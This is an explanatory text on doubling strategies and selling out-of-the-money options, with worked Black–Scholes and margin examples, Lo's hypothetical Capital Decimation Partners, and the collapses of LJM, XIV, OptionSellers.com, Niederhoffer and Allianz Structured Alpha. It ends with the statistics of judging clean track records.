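Leeson's trades became public because Barings collapsed. Brown, Gallagher and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in funds that had not failed. For *Double or Nothing* (2004), they obtained confidential daily transactions for 40 Australian share funds between January 1995 and June 2002. The 26 firms that ran these funds managed more than 60% of the industry's institutional assets.

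The authors first simulated a doubling trader who could trade 24 times a year. Across all outcomes, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.05, compared with 0.70 for holding the market. But 99.6% of the traders survived the year, and the survivors had a Sharpe ratio of 1.96. If the years were independent, about 96% would survive a decade.

In the real data, the authors examined trades in each stock separately. They checked whether a fund bought more as a holding fell further below its high-water mark, roughly the highest value it had reached, and sold the excess once the holding rose above that mark. Six of the 40 funds traded in a way that the authors could not distinguish from doubling. These six were among the best performers, and across the sample the pattern tended to be stronger in funds with higher Sharpe ratios.

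The size of the purchases suggests much milder trading than Leeson's. In two of the six funds, each extra dollar of loss on a holding went with about four cents more buying per trade. By comparison, the doubling trader in the table above buys $99 of stock after her first $1 loss, if each contract is for one share priced in dollars. The two funds behaved more like doublers after gains, with one selling 89 cents of stock and the other 97 cents for every dollar above the high-water mark.

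All six funds paid their managers annual performance bonuses and none gave them a significant ownership stake, whereas managers had a stake in half of the other funds. That fits the idea that short-term pay encourages doubling, but it does not show that anyone intended to improve the reported results at investors' expense. A management team with that aim should have doubled across the whole fund by putting more money into shares after the fund fell, and Brown and colleagues found little evidence of this. The managers may have disliked selling at a loss and treated each stock as a separate gamble. Brown and colleagues also tested whether the funds were restoring each stock to its usual share of the portfolio. They found that this explained little of the trading, but they could not rule out that some managers had good reasons to think the fallen stocks were cheap.

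### When buying more after a fall is sound

Buying more after a fall makes sense when the buyer knows what the asset is worth. Suppose a bond is certain to pay 100 in a year. A buyer with 925 in cash buys five at 95 and, when the price falls, five more at 90. She will receive 1,000 and gain 75, whatever happens to the price in the meantime. The fall helped her because it doubled her profit on each of the last five bonds, from 5 to 10.

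Another buyer has only 100 of her own and borrows 850 to buy ten bonds at 95. If the price falls to 85, the broker can sell her bonds to recover the loan, which leaves her with nothing although she was right about their value. *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Choice in Markets with Arbitrage Opportunities* (Liu and Longstaff, 2000) makes the same point about true arbitrage. In theory, arbitrage offers infinite profits to anyone who can take an unlimited position, but margin requirements limit the position an investor can take.

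Buying is sound, rather than a form of doubling, when the buyer sets a maximum position before the first purchase and can afford to hold it until the asset pays what it is worth. The first bond buyer met this condition, but the second did not, even though she never bought more after a fall. Leeson had no such maximum, because the size of his next purchase depended on how much he had already lost. The value of most shares can only be estimated, and a falling price may be evidence that the estimate was too high. A buyer who keeps to her maximum can still lose money in that case, but no more than she has already decided she can bear.

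## Selling options far from the market price

An investor who sells options can get the same pattern of results as a doubling player without ever raising a stake.

A put is an option to sell at a fixed price, the strike, and a call is an option to buy at that price. The simplest options on a share index settle in cash on a single date, the expiry. The buyer of a put pays the seller a premium at the start. If the index S ends below the strike K, the seller pays the buyer the difference, and otherwise she pays nothing. Her result at expiry is therefore

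premium − max(K − S, 0).

For the seller of a call, the last term is max(S − K, 0), which has no upper limit.

A put is out of the money when its strike is below the current index, so it would pay nothing if it expired now. Investors buy such puts as insurance against a crash. On his blog Econbrowser, the economist James Hamilton gives an example from late 2005, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was at about 1,250. A put that would pay $100 for every point below 1,150 the following March cost about $750. The seller would keep the $750 if the index stayed above 1,150, but would lose $14,250 if it fell to 1,000. Selling such options is a short-volatility strategy, which earns steadily while prices are stable and loses heavily when they move sharply.

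### The price of one put

At a zero interest rate, the Black–Scholes formula gives the price of a put as

P = K·N(−d2) − S·N(−d1),

where d1 = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2]/(σ√T) and d2 = d1 − σ√T.

Here T is the time to expiry in years, σ is the volatility (the standard deviation of the index's returns over a year), and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

With the index at 100, a strike of 90, one month to expiry and a volatility of 20%, d1 is 1.854 and d2 is 1.796. The premium is 90 × 0.03624 − 100 × 0.03189, or about 0.073.

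N(−d2) is the probability in the model that the put will pay out, here 3.6%. The seller keeps the whole premium in the other 96.4% of cases. When the put pays out, it pays 2.02 on average, so she loses an average of 1.95 after subtracting the premium. Her break-even loss probability is 0.073/(0.073 + 1.95), or 3.6%. This equals the probability of a payout because the formula sets the premium so that her expected gain is zero under risk-neutral probabilities.

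The price of the put can rise long before expiry. Suppose the index falls to 93 the next day and implied volatility jumps to 50%. Implied volatility is the value of σ at which the formula gives the price buyers are paying, and it rises when they want more protection.

| Price of the put one day later | Volatility 20% | Volatility 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 100 | 0.07 | 1.79 |
| Index at 93 | 0.91 | 3.81 |

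The put now costs 52 times the premium, although it is still out of the money.

### How a loss on paper becomes ruin

The seller owes nothing until expiry, but her broker will respond to the new price before then. Suppose she has capital of 1,000 units, and for each put the broker requires collateral of 15% of the index minus the amount by which the put is out of the money. *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds* (Chan, Getmansky and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar rule. While the market is calm, the requirement is 15 − 10 = 5 units per put, so she can sell 200 puts and collect 14.7 units, a return of 1.5% in a month.

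After the fall, the broker values her puts at 3.81 each and deducts the loss of 748 units from her capital, which leaves 252. The requirement also rises to 13.95 − 3 = 10.95 units per put, because the index is now closer to the strike. She needs 2,190 units to keep all 200 puts. With 252 she can keep only about 23, so she must buy back the other 177 immediately.

Few people want to sell puts on such a day, and those who do will ask a high price. They often protect themselves by selling the index, which pushes it closer to the strike. Other traders who had already sold puts face the same demand from their brokers and are buying too. Each rise in the price of the puts adds to the loss on those she hasn't bought back, so she has to buy back more. She has nothing left if the price reaches 5.07 per put, which happens if implied volatility rises from 50% to about 62%, even if the index falls no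 further.

Chan and colleagues call this process a "death spiral". It is worse when the assets are hard to trade, because forced trades then move prices further. If the index stays at 93 until expiry, all 200 puts expire worthless, and a seller who was able to wait keeps the 14.7 units.

The number of puts she sold determines whether she can wait:

| Puts sold | Premium received | Loss the next day | Capital left | Capital required |
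|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 75 | 925 | 219 |
| 68 | 5.0 | 254 | 746 | 745 |
| 200 | 14.7 | 748 | 252 | 2,190 |

She can sell at most 68 puts, about a third of what the broker allowed the day before, and still keep her position through this day.

*Option Strategies* (Santa-Clara and Saretto, 2004) examines S&P 500 option prices from 1985 to 2002. Before costs, selling puts about 10% out of the money and 45 days from expiry earned an average of 59% a month on the premium. The worst month lost 20 times the premium, enough to erase the gains from about 34 average months. Selling strangles, which combine an out-of-the-money put with an out-of-the-money call, had some of the highest Sharpe ratios in the study. The short-dated strangle's Sharpe ratio became negative once the study included margin calls, which forced the seller to close the trade when it was losing the most. Santa-Clara and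 Saretto also found some evidence that exchanges set margin too high for the actual risk. Lower margin would prevent some forced closures, but it would also let sellers take larger positions.

### Capital Decimation Partners

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) shows how good such a strategy can look. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools for wealthy and institutional clients, and they often keep their methods secret. Lo invented an imaginary hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, and calculated how it would have performed at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

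| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average month | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation, monthly | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Sharpe ratio, annual | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return as Lo reports it | 2,721% | 367% |

The last row gives the final value as a percentage of the starting value. The fund's yearly returns compound to 27.2 times its starting capital, a gain of about 2,620%. The index gained 267%.

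The fund needs no skill to produce this record. Each month it sells S&P 500 puts that are about 7% out of the money and expire within three months. It sells as many as it can while keeping the required margin within about 60% of its capital. It starts with $10 million and first sells 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 when the index is at 387. These puts cover $89 million of the index.

In Lo's monthly accounts for 1992, margin requirements determined how many puts the fund could sell. In January the index rose by 8% and the margin on the first puts fell from $6.1 million to $0.7 million, so the fund sold another 1,950. In February the index fell by less than 2%. The fund made money because the puts became cheaper as time passed, but its total margin requirement rose by 48% to more than it could meet, so it had to reduce its position by 704 puts.

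In October the index fell 2.6%, which cost the fund $385,000 and forced it to cut its position from 2,370 puts to 1,873. The index recovered in November, and the remaining puts gained $1.1 million. The 497 puts it had closed would have gained another $300,000.

A reader of Econbrowser pointed out an error in the accounts. The recorded profits on the first 2,300 puts exceed the premium received by $805,000, but a seller can't earn more than the premium. A smaller omission in December partly offsets this error. If the positions stay the same, correcting both lowers the 1992 return from 47% to about 39%. The fund would still have multiplied its capital by about 26 over the eight years.

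Its worst period was August and September 1998, when it lost 32% while the index lost 14%. It then gained 27% in October and 23% in November, and ended the year up 87%. An investor could easily have taken this recovery as evidence that the manager knew how to handle a crisis.

The eight years include no fall large enough to ruin the fund. Even without a margin call, losses on the first 2,300 puts would have used up all its capital if the index had ended 19.4% below its starting level. The S&P 500 fell by about 20% on 19 October 1987 alone, a little over four years before the record begins. In the sense used here, Capital Decimation Partners has a clean record and a hidden ruin tail. Hamilton concludes that the fund would eventually lose everything if it kept going, because it uses its gains to make larger bets.

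### The same payoff from trading shares

An investor who saw the first fund's positions would recognise the strategy at once. Lo's second hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, trades shares to copy the result of selling puts, without ever selling an option. This technique is called delta hedging.

The delta of a put is the change in its price when the share or index rises by one point. In the formula it is −N(−d1). When the index rises by one point from 100, the seller of 100 puts in the example above gains about as much as if she owned 3.2 units of the index. At 93, if volatility stays at 20%, her position behaves like 27 units. A trader can therefore copy her position by owning 3.2 units at 100, buying more as the index falls until he has 27 at 93, and selling them as it rises again.

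If the price moves up and down without going far, the trader repeatedly buys low and sells high, and these small gains replace the premium. If the price keeps falling, he keeps buying and his losses grow. His trades look like the "averaging down" described earlier, or like those of an investor who prefers cheap shares.

Lo shows six months of weekly positions in one of the fund's 500 stocks. These positions replicate selling two-year puts on 10 million shares, with a strike of $25 when the price is $40. When the price falls from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund raises its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013, and its borrowing from about $249,000 to $1.24 million. Four weeks later the price is back near $40, and the fund holds 5,843 shares. An investor with a complete list of these trades would still have to work out the rule behind them to learn that the fund would own up to 10 million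 shares if the price collapsed.

Chan and colleagues add that selling puts on individual shares brings in more total premium than selling a put on the index that contains them. The second fund's record should therefore look even better than the first's.

The copy works only if prices move gradually. If the index fell from 100 to 80 overnight, the seller of 100 actual puts would owe 1,000, while the trader holding 3.2 units of the index would lose 64. But to keep following his rule, the trader would then have to buy nearly 100 units in a collapsing market.

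### Fair pay or a short sample

Lo does not claim that selling insurance against crashes is always a mistake. Companies that insure other insurers against catastrophes take a similar risk openly and set aside capital for the losses. Researchers disagree about whether option sellers can expect a profit, because the record contains so few crashes.

Part of the evidence comes from straddles, which combine a put and a call with the same strike. The buyer gains from a large move in either direction. Coval and Shumway (2001), in *Expected Option Returns*, studied straddles on the S&P index, weighted to have no net exposure to the market's direction. Buyers lost about 3% a week on average. A rising market cannot explain this, so Coval and Shumway suggest that investors pay extra for protection against changes in volatility, which economists call the volatility risk premium.

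*Understanding Index Option Returns* (Broadie, Chernov and Johannes, 2006) reports that options on S&P 500 futures had an average implied volatility of 17% from August 1987 to June 2005, while actual volatility was 15%. The price of a straddle is almost proportional to volatility, so this difference alone would cost a buyer about 12% a month, compared with an actual average loss of 15.7%. A two-point difference matters more for options far from the market price. If volatility turned out to be 18% instead of 20%, the put in the example above would be worth 0.039, and almost half of the 0.073 premium would be the seller's profit.

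The results for out-of-the-money puts look even more favourable to sellers, but they are much less reliable. In the 215 months that Broadie and colleagues studied, buyers of one-month puts 6% out of the money lost an average of 57% a month. A standard statistical test makes this look like overwhelming evidence that the puts cost too much, but the test has two faults here. It assumes that fairly priced puts would break even on average, when they should lose money because they are bets against a market that tends to rise. It also relies on the normal distribution, which fits these returns poorly because most of the puts expire worthless and a few return more than ten times their price.

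Broadie and colleagues simulated 25,000 histories of 215 months each, assuming that the Black–Scholes model is true and that the index has the volatility and average return of the real one. Under these assumptions, the expected return on the puts is −21% a month. The average monthly return over a single history still varied widely, with the middle 90% between −65% and +28%. In about 8% of the histories, buyers did at least as badly as in the real data. When volatility also changed at random, the figure rose to 24%. Nearly 18 years of returns are therefore too few to show that these puts were overpriced, even though the average loss was so large.

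The average also changes greatly with the period:

| Period | Average monthly return to buyers of 6% out-of-the-money puts |
|---|---|
| August 1987 to June 2005 | −57% |
| January 1988 to June 2005 | −65% |
| January 1995 to September 2000 | −86% |
| October 2000 to February 2003 | +67% |

Leaving out only the first five months, which include the 1987 crash, makes selling puts look noticeably better.

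The straddle results are harder to attribute to chance. Almost none of the same simulated histories produced losses as large as the real ones. Broadie and colleagues could match the losses by assuming that investors demanded extra return for the risk of sudden jumps in the index, or that investors allowed for their own uncertainty about how the index behaves. Either assumption could make the premium fair compensation, but the researchers chose plausible values for these effects and did not prove that investors behaved that way. *Pricing of Volatility and Jump Risks in the Cross-Section*, which uses the same method, finds that the market's average rise cannot by itself explain the large losses on out-of-the-money options, but that a premium for volatility risk can.

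Santa-Clara and Saretto calculated that an investor would refuse to sell options only if crashes were two or three times as frequent as in their sample, which had one in 17 years. They considered such a rate implausible. But one crash is very weak evidence about how often crashes happen, and a true rate twice as high would often produce a sample with only one. To test their results, they drew 1,000 new samples at random from the months in their data. About 37% of such samples leave out the month with the crash, and none can contain a worse crash.

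### Pay depends on how much the seller already holds

Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, estimate the return an investor should require for taking this kind of risk. They found that simple strategies of selling index puts matched the returns and risks of broad hedge fund indices from 1996 to 2010, before fees. The usual method, which considers only how a fund moves with the market on average, implies a required return of about 3% a year. For an endowment with a large share of its money in hedge funds, they estimate a required return of 6.9% to 8.7%.

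The difference arises because a fund that behaves like a seller of puts loses most when the investor's shares are also falling. The more of the fund she owns, the poorer she already is when the next loss arrives, so she needs a higher return for each additional unit of risk. Jurek and Stafford still find that index puts were expensive, but the overpricing they find is at most a tenth of what earlier studies reported. An investor who put half her money into selling index puts earned no statistically reliable profit beyond the required return, but investors with smaller positions did earn one.

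More recent data suggest that even the smaller profit may have gone. In *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) measure the "alpha" of index options, the return that their exposure to the market does not explain. Buyers' alpha was strongly negative after 1987, but since a break in the data around 2010 it has been indistinguishable from zero. Dew-Becker and Giglio attribute the change to lower trading costs and fewer obstacles to selling options. Market makers in these options used to lose money when prices moved sharply, and they charged for that risk. After the financial crisis, their overall position became neutral or gained from such moves.

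Fifteen years is still a short period for measuring the cost of rare crashes, so a small premium may remain. Dew-Becker and Giglio have a longer record, going back to 1926, of what they call synthetic options. They construct these by trading the market itself, as Lo's second fund did. The synthetic options gained from every crash in that period, but their alpha was indistinguishable from zero throughout, even before trading costs. If that is right, a seller who copied index puts by trading shares would have taken the risk of a crash for almost a century without earning anything extra for it.

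### A positive premium and a safe position

A seller can take too large a position even if selling puts is profitable on average. Suppose that a day like the one in the example, with the index down to 93 and a rush to buy back puts, comes once every 120 months on average, and that no other losses occur. The seller of 200 puts gains 14.7 units in an ordinary month and loses her 1,000 units in the bad one. She would break even if the probability of a bad month were 14.7/1,014.7, or 1.4%. The actual probability is 0.8%, so she makes an average of 6.2 units a month while she is in business, but she has a 63% chance of ruin within ten years.

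With 20 puts she would earn only 1.5 units a month. On the same bad day she would lose 7.5% of her capital on paper, but she could then wait for the puts to expire.

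## Option-selling funds that failed after years of gains

LJM, an investment firm in Chicago, used much of the strategy of Lo's hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, with real money. It sold short-dated, out-of-the-money options on S&P 500 futures, mostly puts and some calls, and bought a smaller number of options closer to the market price as a partial hedge. In February 2018 it lost about 80% of its clients' money in two days. Its failure is the best documented of five that followed years of gains from selling options or something very similar.

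### LJM

LJM's founder, Anthony Caine, first offered the strategy to institutions and wealthy clients. *LJM Preservation and Growth Fund Plummets In Value During VIX Spike*, a post by the law firm InvestorLawyers, traces the business to 1998. In January 2013, Caine opened the strategy to ordinary investors through a mutual fund, the LJM Preservation & Growth Fund, which aimed to earn 8% to 12% a year. More aggressive versions used less hedging and aimed for 18% or more.

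LJM's mutual fund had smoother returns than the S&P 500, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, although it suffered large losses in 2014 and 2015. Its worst day before mid-2016 was a loss of about 9%. LJM advertised how well the strategy had done in the 2008 crash. Assets across its funds grew from about $450 million in February 2016 to about $1.3 billion two years later, with more than $800 million of that in the mutual fund.

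Most of the evidence about what happened inside LJM comes from the *Complaint* (2021) that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed against the firm, Caine and his co-manager, Anish Parvataneni. The defendants settled in 2025, so its claims remain allegations.

According to the complaint, investors kept asking how much they could lose in an extreme market. In April 2016 Caine wrote to his chief risk officer that the straight answers were "Real ugly. Hell I would run." He asked for something more positive that the sales staff could use. From June 2016 LJM told investors that the worst loss would be around 20% for the mutual fund and 30% to 35% for the more aggressive versions. It claimed to have calculated these figures from past events such as the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008. The SEC alleged that the risk officer had instead taken the mutual fund's worst day on record,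 doubled it and rounded up.

An estimate of this kind depends on the market conditions the fund happens to have traded through. If the fund's worst day had been a 3% loss, the same method would have put the worst case at 6%, even with exactly the same options in the portfolio.

LJM had a better method, software that applied the share-price and volatility moves from eleven past events to the current portfolio every trading day. The SEC alleged that in the 18 months before June 2016, most of these scenarios showed losses well above 20% for the mutual fund. From late 2016 to early 2018, the largest loss in the tests exceeded the published worst case on nearly every trading day, and it often approached or exceeded 100% of the funds' value. Caine testified that he had never seen the test reports.

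The risk rose further in late 2017, when the market was unusually calm and options were cheap. In the earlier pricing example, the one-month put that sells for 0.073 at a volatility of 20% sells for about 0.001 at 12%. To collect the same income, the seller must sell nearly 70 times as many puts or raise the strike from 90 to about 94.5, so that a 5.5% fall is enough to trigger a payout. Caine had told investors that LJM would accept lower returns in calm markets. According to the SEC, LJM instead sold more puts, with strikes closer to the market price and fewer hedges.

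Another internal report estimated how much the mutual fund would lose if the S&P 500 fell by 5% and implied volatility rose by half. The estimated loss averaged 17.6% from January 2016 to September 2017. It then climbed from 18.6% at the start of October to 61.4% on 31 January 2018. During those months, LJM assured clients in its newsletters that the level of risk had not changed.

In late December Caine wrote that he was "a bit scared of the main portfolios". The SEC alleged that at two meetings in January he rejected proposals to reduce the risk, although Parvataneni had a plan he could have carried out the same day. Closing positions would have meant accepting losses that LJM was unlikely to recover by the end of the quarter. A gambler who doubles the bet after each loss has the same reason to keep betting, because stopping makes the loss final.

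On Friday 2 February and Monday 5 February, the S&P 500 fell just over 6% in total. The VIX, an index of the one-month volatility implied by S&P 500 option prices, rose 177%. After Monday's close, LJM's broker ordered it to liquidate its remaining positions to meet margin requirements. The mutual fund's share price fell from $9.67 to $4.27 on Monday and to $1.94 on Tuesday, according to *How LJM Preservation And Growth Failed Investors*, a news article that the user Ted reposted on an investors' forum. Monday's 56% fall was about six times the worst one-day loss LJM had used to derive its estimate. LJM lost more than $1 billion across all its funds.

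Caine categorically denied the charges in 2021. He said that LJM had fully disclosed the risk of loss and kept to its usual practices, and that the one-day rise in the VIX was twice the previous record. He also said that he had lost over $100 million and that LJM's portfolio managers had put more than $500,000 of new money into the funds on 1 February. If those figures are right, the managers probably believed in the strategy, but that does not explain where the 20% came from. A worst-case estimate is also supposed to allow for moves larger than any on record.

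The SEC (2025) announced that all the defendants accepted final judgments on 30 June 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. Caine and his firms must pay back about $4.6 million, including interest, and Caine must pay a $500,000 penalty. He may not manage money for anyone outside his immediate family for three years. Parvataneni owes about $720,000 plus a $200,000 penalty, and his ban lasts one year. The risk officer had settled earlier. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2021) found in its order against him that his statements about worst-case losses were false and misleading.

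### Victor Niederhoffer

Victor Niederhoffer, a former squash champion and academic, became one of the most admired speculators in the United States. According to *About Victor Niederhoffer*, a page on his own website, Daily Speculations, his firm returned 35% a year from its start through 1996, when the industry publication MAR ranked him first among the world's hedge fund managers.

His record already contained serious warnings. Foster (2003) reports in *Renaissance man's nine lives* that the 1987 crash nearly ruined him. In August 1997 he bet heavily on a recovery in Thailand and lost nearly half of a fund that *The iconoclast of Brooklyn* puts at $130 million.

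Niederhoffer had also sold puts on the S&P 500, convinced that the index would rise. On 27 October 1997 the Dow Jones industrial average fell by more than 7%. He could not meet a margin call, and the forced sale of his positions wiped out a portfolio of $70 million, according to Euromoney's *Overgrown and full of deadwood*. The fall was about a third as large as the one he had survived ten years earlier, but he had far less capital left to absorb it.

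Niederhoffer later returned to managing money. FutureBlind's *The Blow-Up Artist* reports that the main fund of his new firm earned 50% a year through 2006 and won a prize, and that his funds gained another 30% to 40% in the first half of 2007. They then collapsed too. An investor who looked only at the new fund's returns would have missed his 1997 failure.

### The XIV note

XIV was a note issued by the bank Credit Suisse that anyone could buy on the stock exchange. The bank promised holders the opposite of each day's percentage change in an index of VIX futures, which rise in price when investors expect larger swings in share prices. Holders sold no options, but they still had a short-volatility strategy. They gained as markets grew calmer and would lose everything if the futures index doubled in a day.

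Credit Suisse launched the XIV note in November 2010, according to *Material Misrepresentations in XIV's Prospectus Led to $700 Million in Losses* (McCann and Meng, 2018). Its value rose for most of the next seven years, with sharp drops in 2011, 2015 and 2016. By early February 2018 investors held $1.9 billion of it.

Credit Suisse warned buyers in the prospectus that the notes' long-term expected value was zero and that they would probably lose all or most of their money if they held the notes for long. The warnings appear in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in a suit by investors. Credit Suisse described the notes as tools for short-term trading, but many buyers of such products used them for long-term bets on calm markets, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The equity market turbulence of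 5 February* (2018).

These products helped cause the jump in volatility that destroyed XIV, because they had to buy VIX futures after the futures rose. Suppose an inverse product has assets of 100 and a short position of 100 in VIX futures. If the futures rise by 30%, its assets shrink to 70 while its short position grows to 130, so it must buy back 60 of futures to make the two equal again. A second product, designed to return double the futures' daily gain, starts with assets of 100 and a long position of 200. After the same rise, it has assets of 160 and a position of 260 but needs a position of 320, so it must also buy 60.

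On 5 February the S&P 500 fell by 4.1%. Issuers of both kinds of product therefore had to buy VIX futures before 16:15, when they published their daily values. According to the BIS, other traders expected this and began bidding up prices around 15:30. Each rise forced the issuers to buy more, much as margin calls force sellers of puts to buy. At 16:08, about 116,000 contracts traded within a minute, roughly a quarter of the market.

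XIV's value fell 96%, from $115.55 on Friday to $4.22 on Monday evening (*Inverse VIX ETN Shuts Down*, 2018). For about an hour after the market closed, the published estimate of its value stayed near $25. The investors' complaint alleges that people bought more than $700 million of notes in that hour, believing XIV had survived. Credit Suisse then used its right to end the note after a one-day fall of 80% or more. Holders lost about $1.8 billion.

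The investors accuse Credit Suisse of issuing millions of new notes, then driving down their value by buying futures, for a profit of at least $475 million. The Second Circuit, which had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, revived part of their suit. The case was still running in 2026, when the investors filed a third amended complaint (Cohen Milstein, *Consol. Third Amended Complaint Set Capital v Credit Suisse*, 2026). The bank had, however, warned buyers in the prospectus that the loss was likely.

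### OptionSellers.com

James Cordier founded OptionSellers.com in Florida in 1999, according to a copy of its website described in Oil & Energy Online's *Natural gas hedge fund crash costs investors millions*. The firm sold deep out-of-the-money options on commodities for about 290 wealthy clients. It often sold strangles, which combine a call and a put, and kept both premiums if the price stayed between the two strikes (Early Retirement Now, 2018). BloombergQuint's *Founder of Stricken Hedge Fund Promoted Naked Option Selling* reported after the collapse that Cordier had publicly recommended "naked" selling, in which the seller holds nothing that would offset a loss on the option.

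The loss on a naked call has no upper limit. In mid-November 2018 the price of natural gas jumped, and on 15 November Cordier's clients learned from an email titled "Catastrophic Loss Event" that calls on natural gas had lost a large part of their money, in a move that "overwhelmed all risk measures in place". SteadyOptions' *James Cordier another options selling firm goes bust* quotes the message.

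The broker INTL FCStone liquidated about 300 accounts and then asked their owners for another $35.3 million, according to Bloomberg's *Broker Seeks $35 Million From Customers of Wiped-Out Fund Manager*. That averages about $118,000 per account, on top of everything the clients had invested. Elfenbein (2018), in *Hedge Fund Manager Apologizes to Clients*, puts the money under management at about $150 million, and a lawyer for some of the clients thought the total loss might be higher.

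In *Short Options Strategy Claims Another Victim*, Melin calls the risk of naked option selling one of the best-known "secrets" in the futures business.

### Structured Alpha

The largest of the five failures was Structured Alpha, a group of funds sold by Allianz Global Investors, the fund management arm of the German insurer Allianz. About 114 institutions invested, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers. The funds held shares or bonds as collateral and traded options, mainly on the S&P 500. One fund aimed to earn 10% to 14% a year more than US Treasury bills, and Alaska's public pension board committed $200 million to it in 2014 on a consultant's advice, according to SWF Institute's *Allianz Global Investors Liquidates Two Structured Alpha Hedge Funds* (2020). By the end of 2019 the funds had attracted about $11 billion.

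The SEC (2023) found that Allianz's Structured Alpha funds performed well until the Covid pandemic began. The S&P 500 then fell by about 34% in five weeks, according to *Allianz Structured Alpha*, a report by the consultancy CMRA. Investors lost more than $5 billion, and some of the funds lost over 90% of their value.

Many of these investors had asked for the right information but received false answers. The SEC (2022) alleged that the managers deleted a digit in one report to change a projected crash loss from 42.15% to 4.15%. In another, they allegedly cut an actual one-day loss from 18.26% to 9.26%, so the good record was partly invented.

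When investors first sued in 2020, the firm called their complaints "without merit", as Law360's *Allianz Investment Arm Sued Over $1B Loss From Virus Crash* reported. In 2022 it admitted violating securities law and agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges. It also agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle the SEC's case and, with its parent company, over $5 billion in compensation. According to the SEC (2025), the courts sentenced the three managers to probation, with home confinement for two of them, and entered the last civil judgments against them in November 2025.

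### The five cases compared

| | Strategy | Record | Money at risk | Trigger | Loss | Warnings beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niederhoffer, October 1997 | Selling S&P 500 puts, among other bets | 35% a year through 1996, by his own account | $130m, then about $70m after August | One-day fall of over 7% in the Dow | The whole fund | Near ruin in 1987; half the fund lost in August 1997 |
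| LJM, February 2018 | Selling options on S&P 500 futures | Mutual fund from 2013; smoother than the index, with large losses in 2014 and 2015 | $1.3bn | Fall of over 6% in two days; VIX up 177% | About 80% | Daily stress tests far above the published 20% (alleged) |
| XIV, February 2018 | Betting against VIX futures | Mostly rising from 2010, with three sharp drops | $1.9bn | One-day fall of 4.1%; forced buying of VIX futures | 96% | Long-term value of zero, according to the prospectus |
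| OptionSellers.com, November 2018 | Selling options on commodities | In business from 1999 | About $150m | Jump in the price of natural gas | Everything, and a further $35.3m claimed by the broker | Well-known danger of naked calls |
| Structured Alpha, March 2020 | Trading S&P 500 options | Good until 2020, but partly falsified | $11bn | Fall of about 34% in five weeks | Over $5bn; above 90% in some funds | Internal crash estimate of 42%, shown to clients as 4% (alleged) |

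Only Structured Alpha failed in a historic fall in share prices. Niederhoffer, LJM and XIV failed after falls of 4% to 7%, far smaller than the one-day fall of about 20% in October 1987. Their positions had become so large, or so sensitive to volatility, that a moderate fall caused them to fail.

LJM and XIV had both recovered from earlier losses. Their records still counted as clean by the definition used here, because none of those losses was ruinous. Recovering from several small shocks can make a strategy look tested, as it did for Lo's hypothetical fund after 1998.

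The hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had to sell its public shareholdings in July 2026, failed differently from the option-selling funds. It had borrowed heavily to buy rising technology shares, Morrow and Towfighi report in *The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players*. Its gains, reportedly more than 400% that year, came from large moves in a few shares rather than a long series of small wins.

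### Option sellers that survived

A list of failures doesn't show how often option sellers fail. Four of these five collapsed between 2018 and 2020, which would be a tenth of the total if 40 funds and products were taking similar risks at the time, but only one in a thousand if there were 4,000. The total is hard to establish because private funds don't have to publish their positions and many close without attracting attention.

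Two other products that bet against volatility, SVXY and ZIV, fell steeply along with XIV on 5 February 2018 but survived. Trading in all three stopped for a time and then resumed, but Credit Suisse ended only XIV, according to ETF Strategy's *Volatility blow-up leads to inverse VIX ETN casualty*. SVXY continued with less leverage from 27 February, according to Barton (2018) in *How XIV imploded*. Lower leverage limits losses, so a product with half of XIV's exposure would lose half its value, rather than all of it, if VIX futures doubled in a day.

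The simple put-selling strategies that Jurek and Stafford studied also survived the crises of 1998 and 2008. The results were calculated from historical prices, but they support the view that a seller with a moderate position can last a long time.

Survival up to a given date is weak evidence of safety. A list of successful short-volatility strategies made in January 2018 could have included LJM, XIV, OptionSellers.com and Structured Alpha. The first three failed within the year, and Structured Alpha failed about two years after the list was made.

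The evidence about warnings is also skewed toward funds that failed. LJM's internal stress tests became public because regulators investigated the fund after it collapsed. Funds that survived may have equally alarming reports, so these cases do not show how reliably such reports predict failure.

An estimate based on the past results of LJM's mutual fund put its worst one-day loss at 20%. But an estimate based on its positions on 31 January put the loss at 61% if the index fell by 5% and implied volatility rose by half. Within a week, the index had fallen slightly more than 5%, volatility had risen by much more than half, and the fund had lost 80%.

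## What a run of clean results can prove

If months are independent, a strategy with probability p of ruin in each month avoids ruin for n months with probability (1 − p)^n. For Strategy H, where p is 1%, the probability of five clean years is 0.99^60, or 55%. The average gain over those five years is 1 unit a month, although H's true average is a loss of 0.21. H produces such a record more often than not, so five clean years are very weak evidence that a strategy makes money.

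### The rule of three

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a clean record. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make a record this clean less than 5% likely. The largest value they keep satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this bound for small clinical trials. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

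p ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is the rule of three. After 60 clean months it gives an upper bound of 5%, and the exact bound is 4.9%. The 95% confidence means that if p were above the bound, fewer than one record in twenty would be this clean. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

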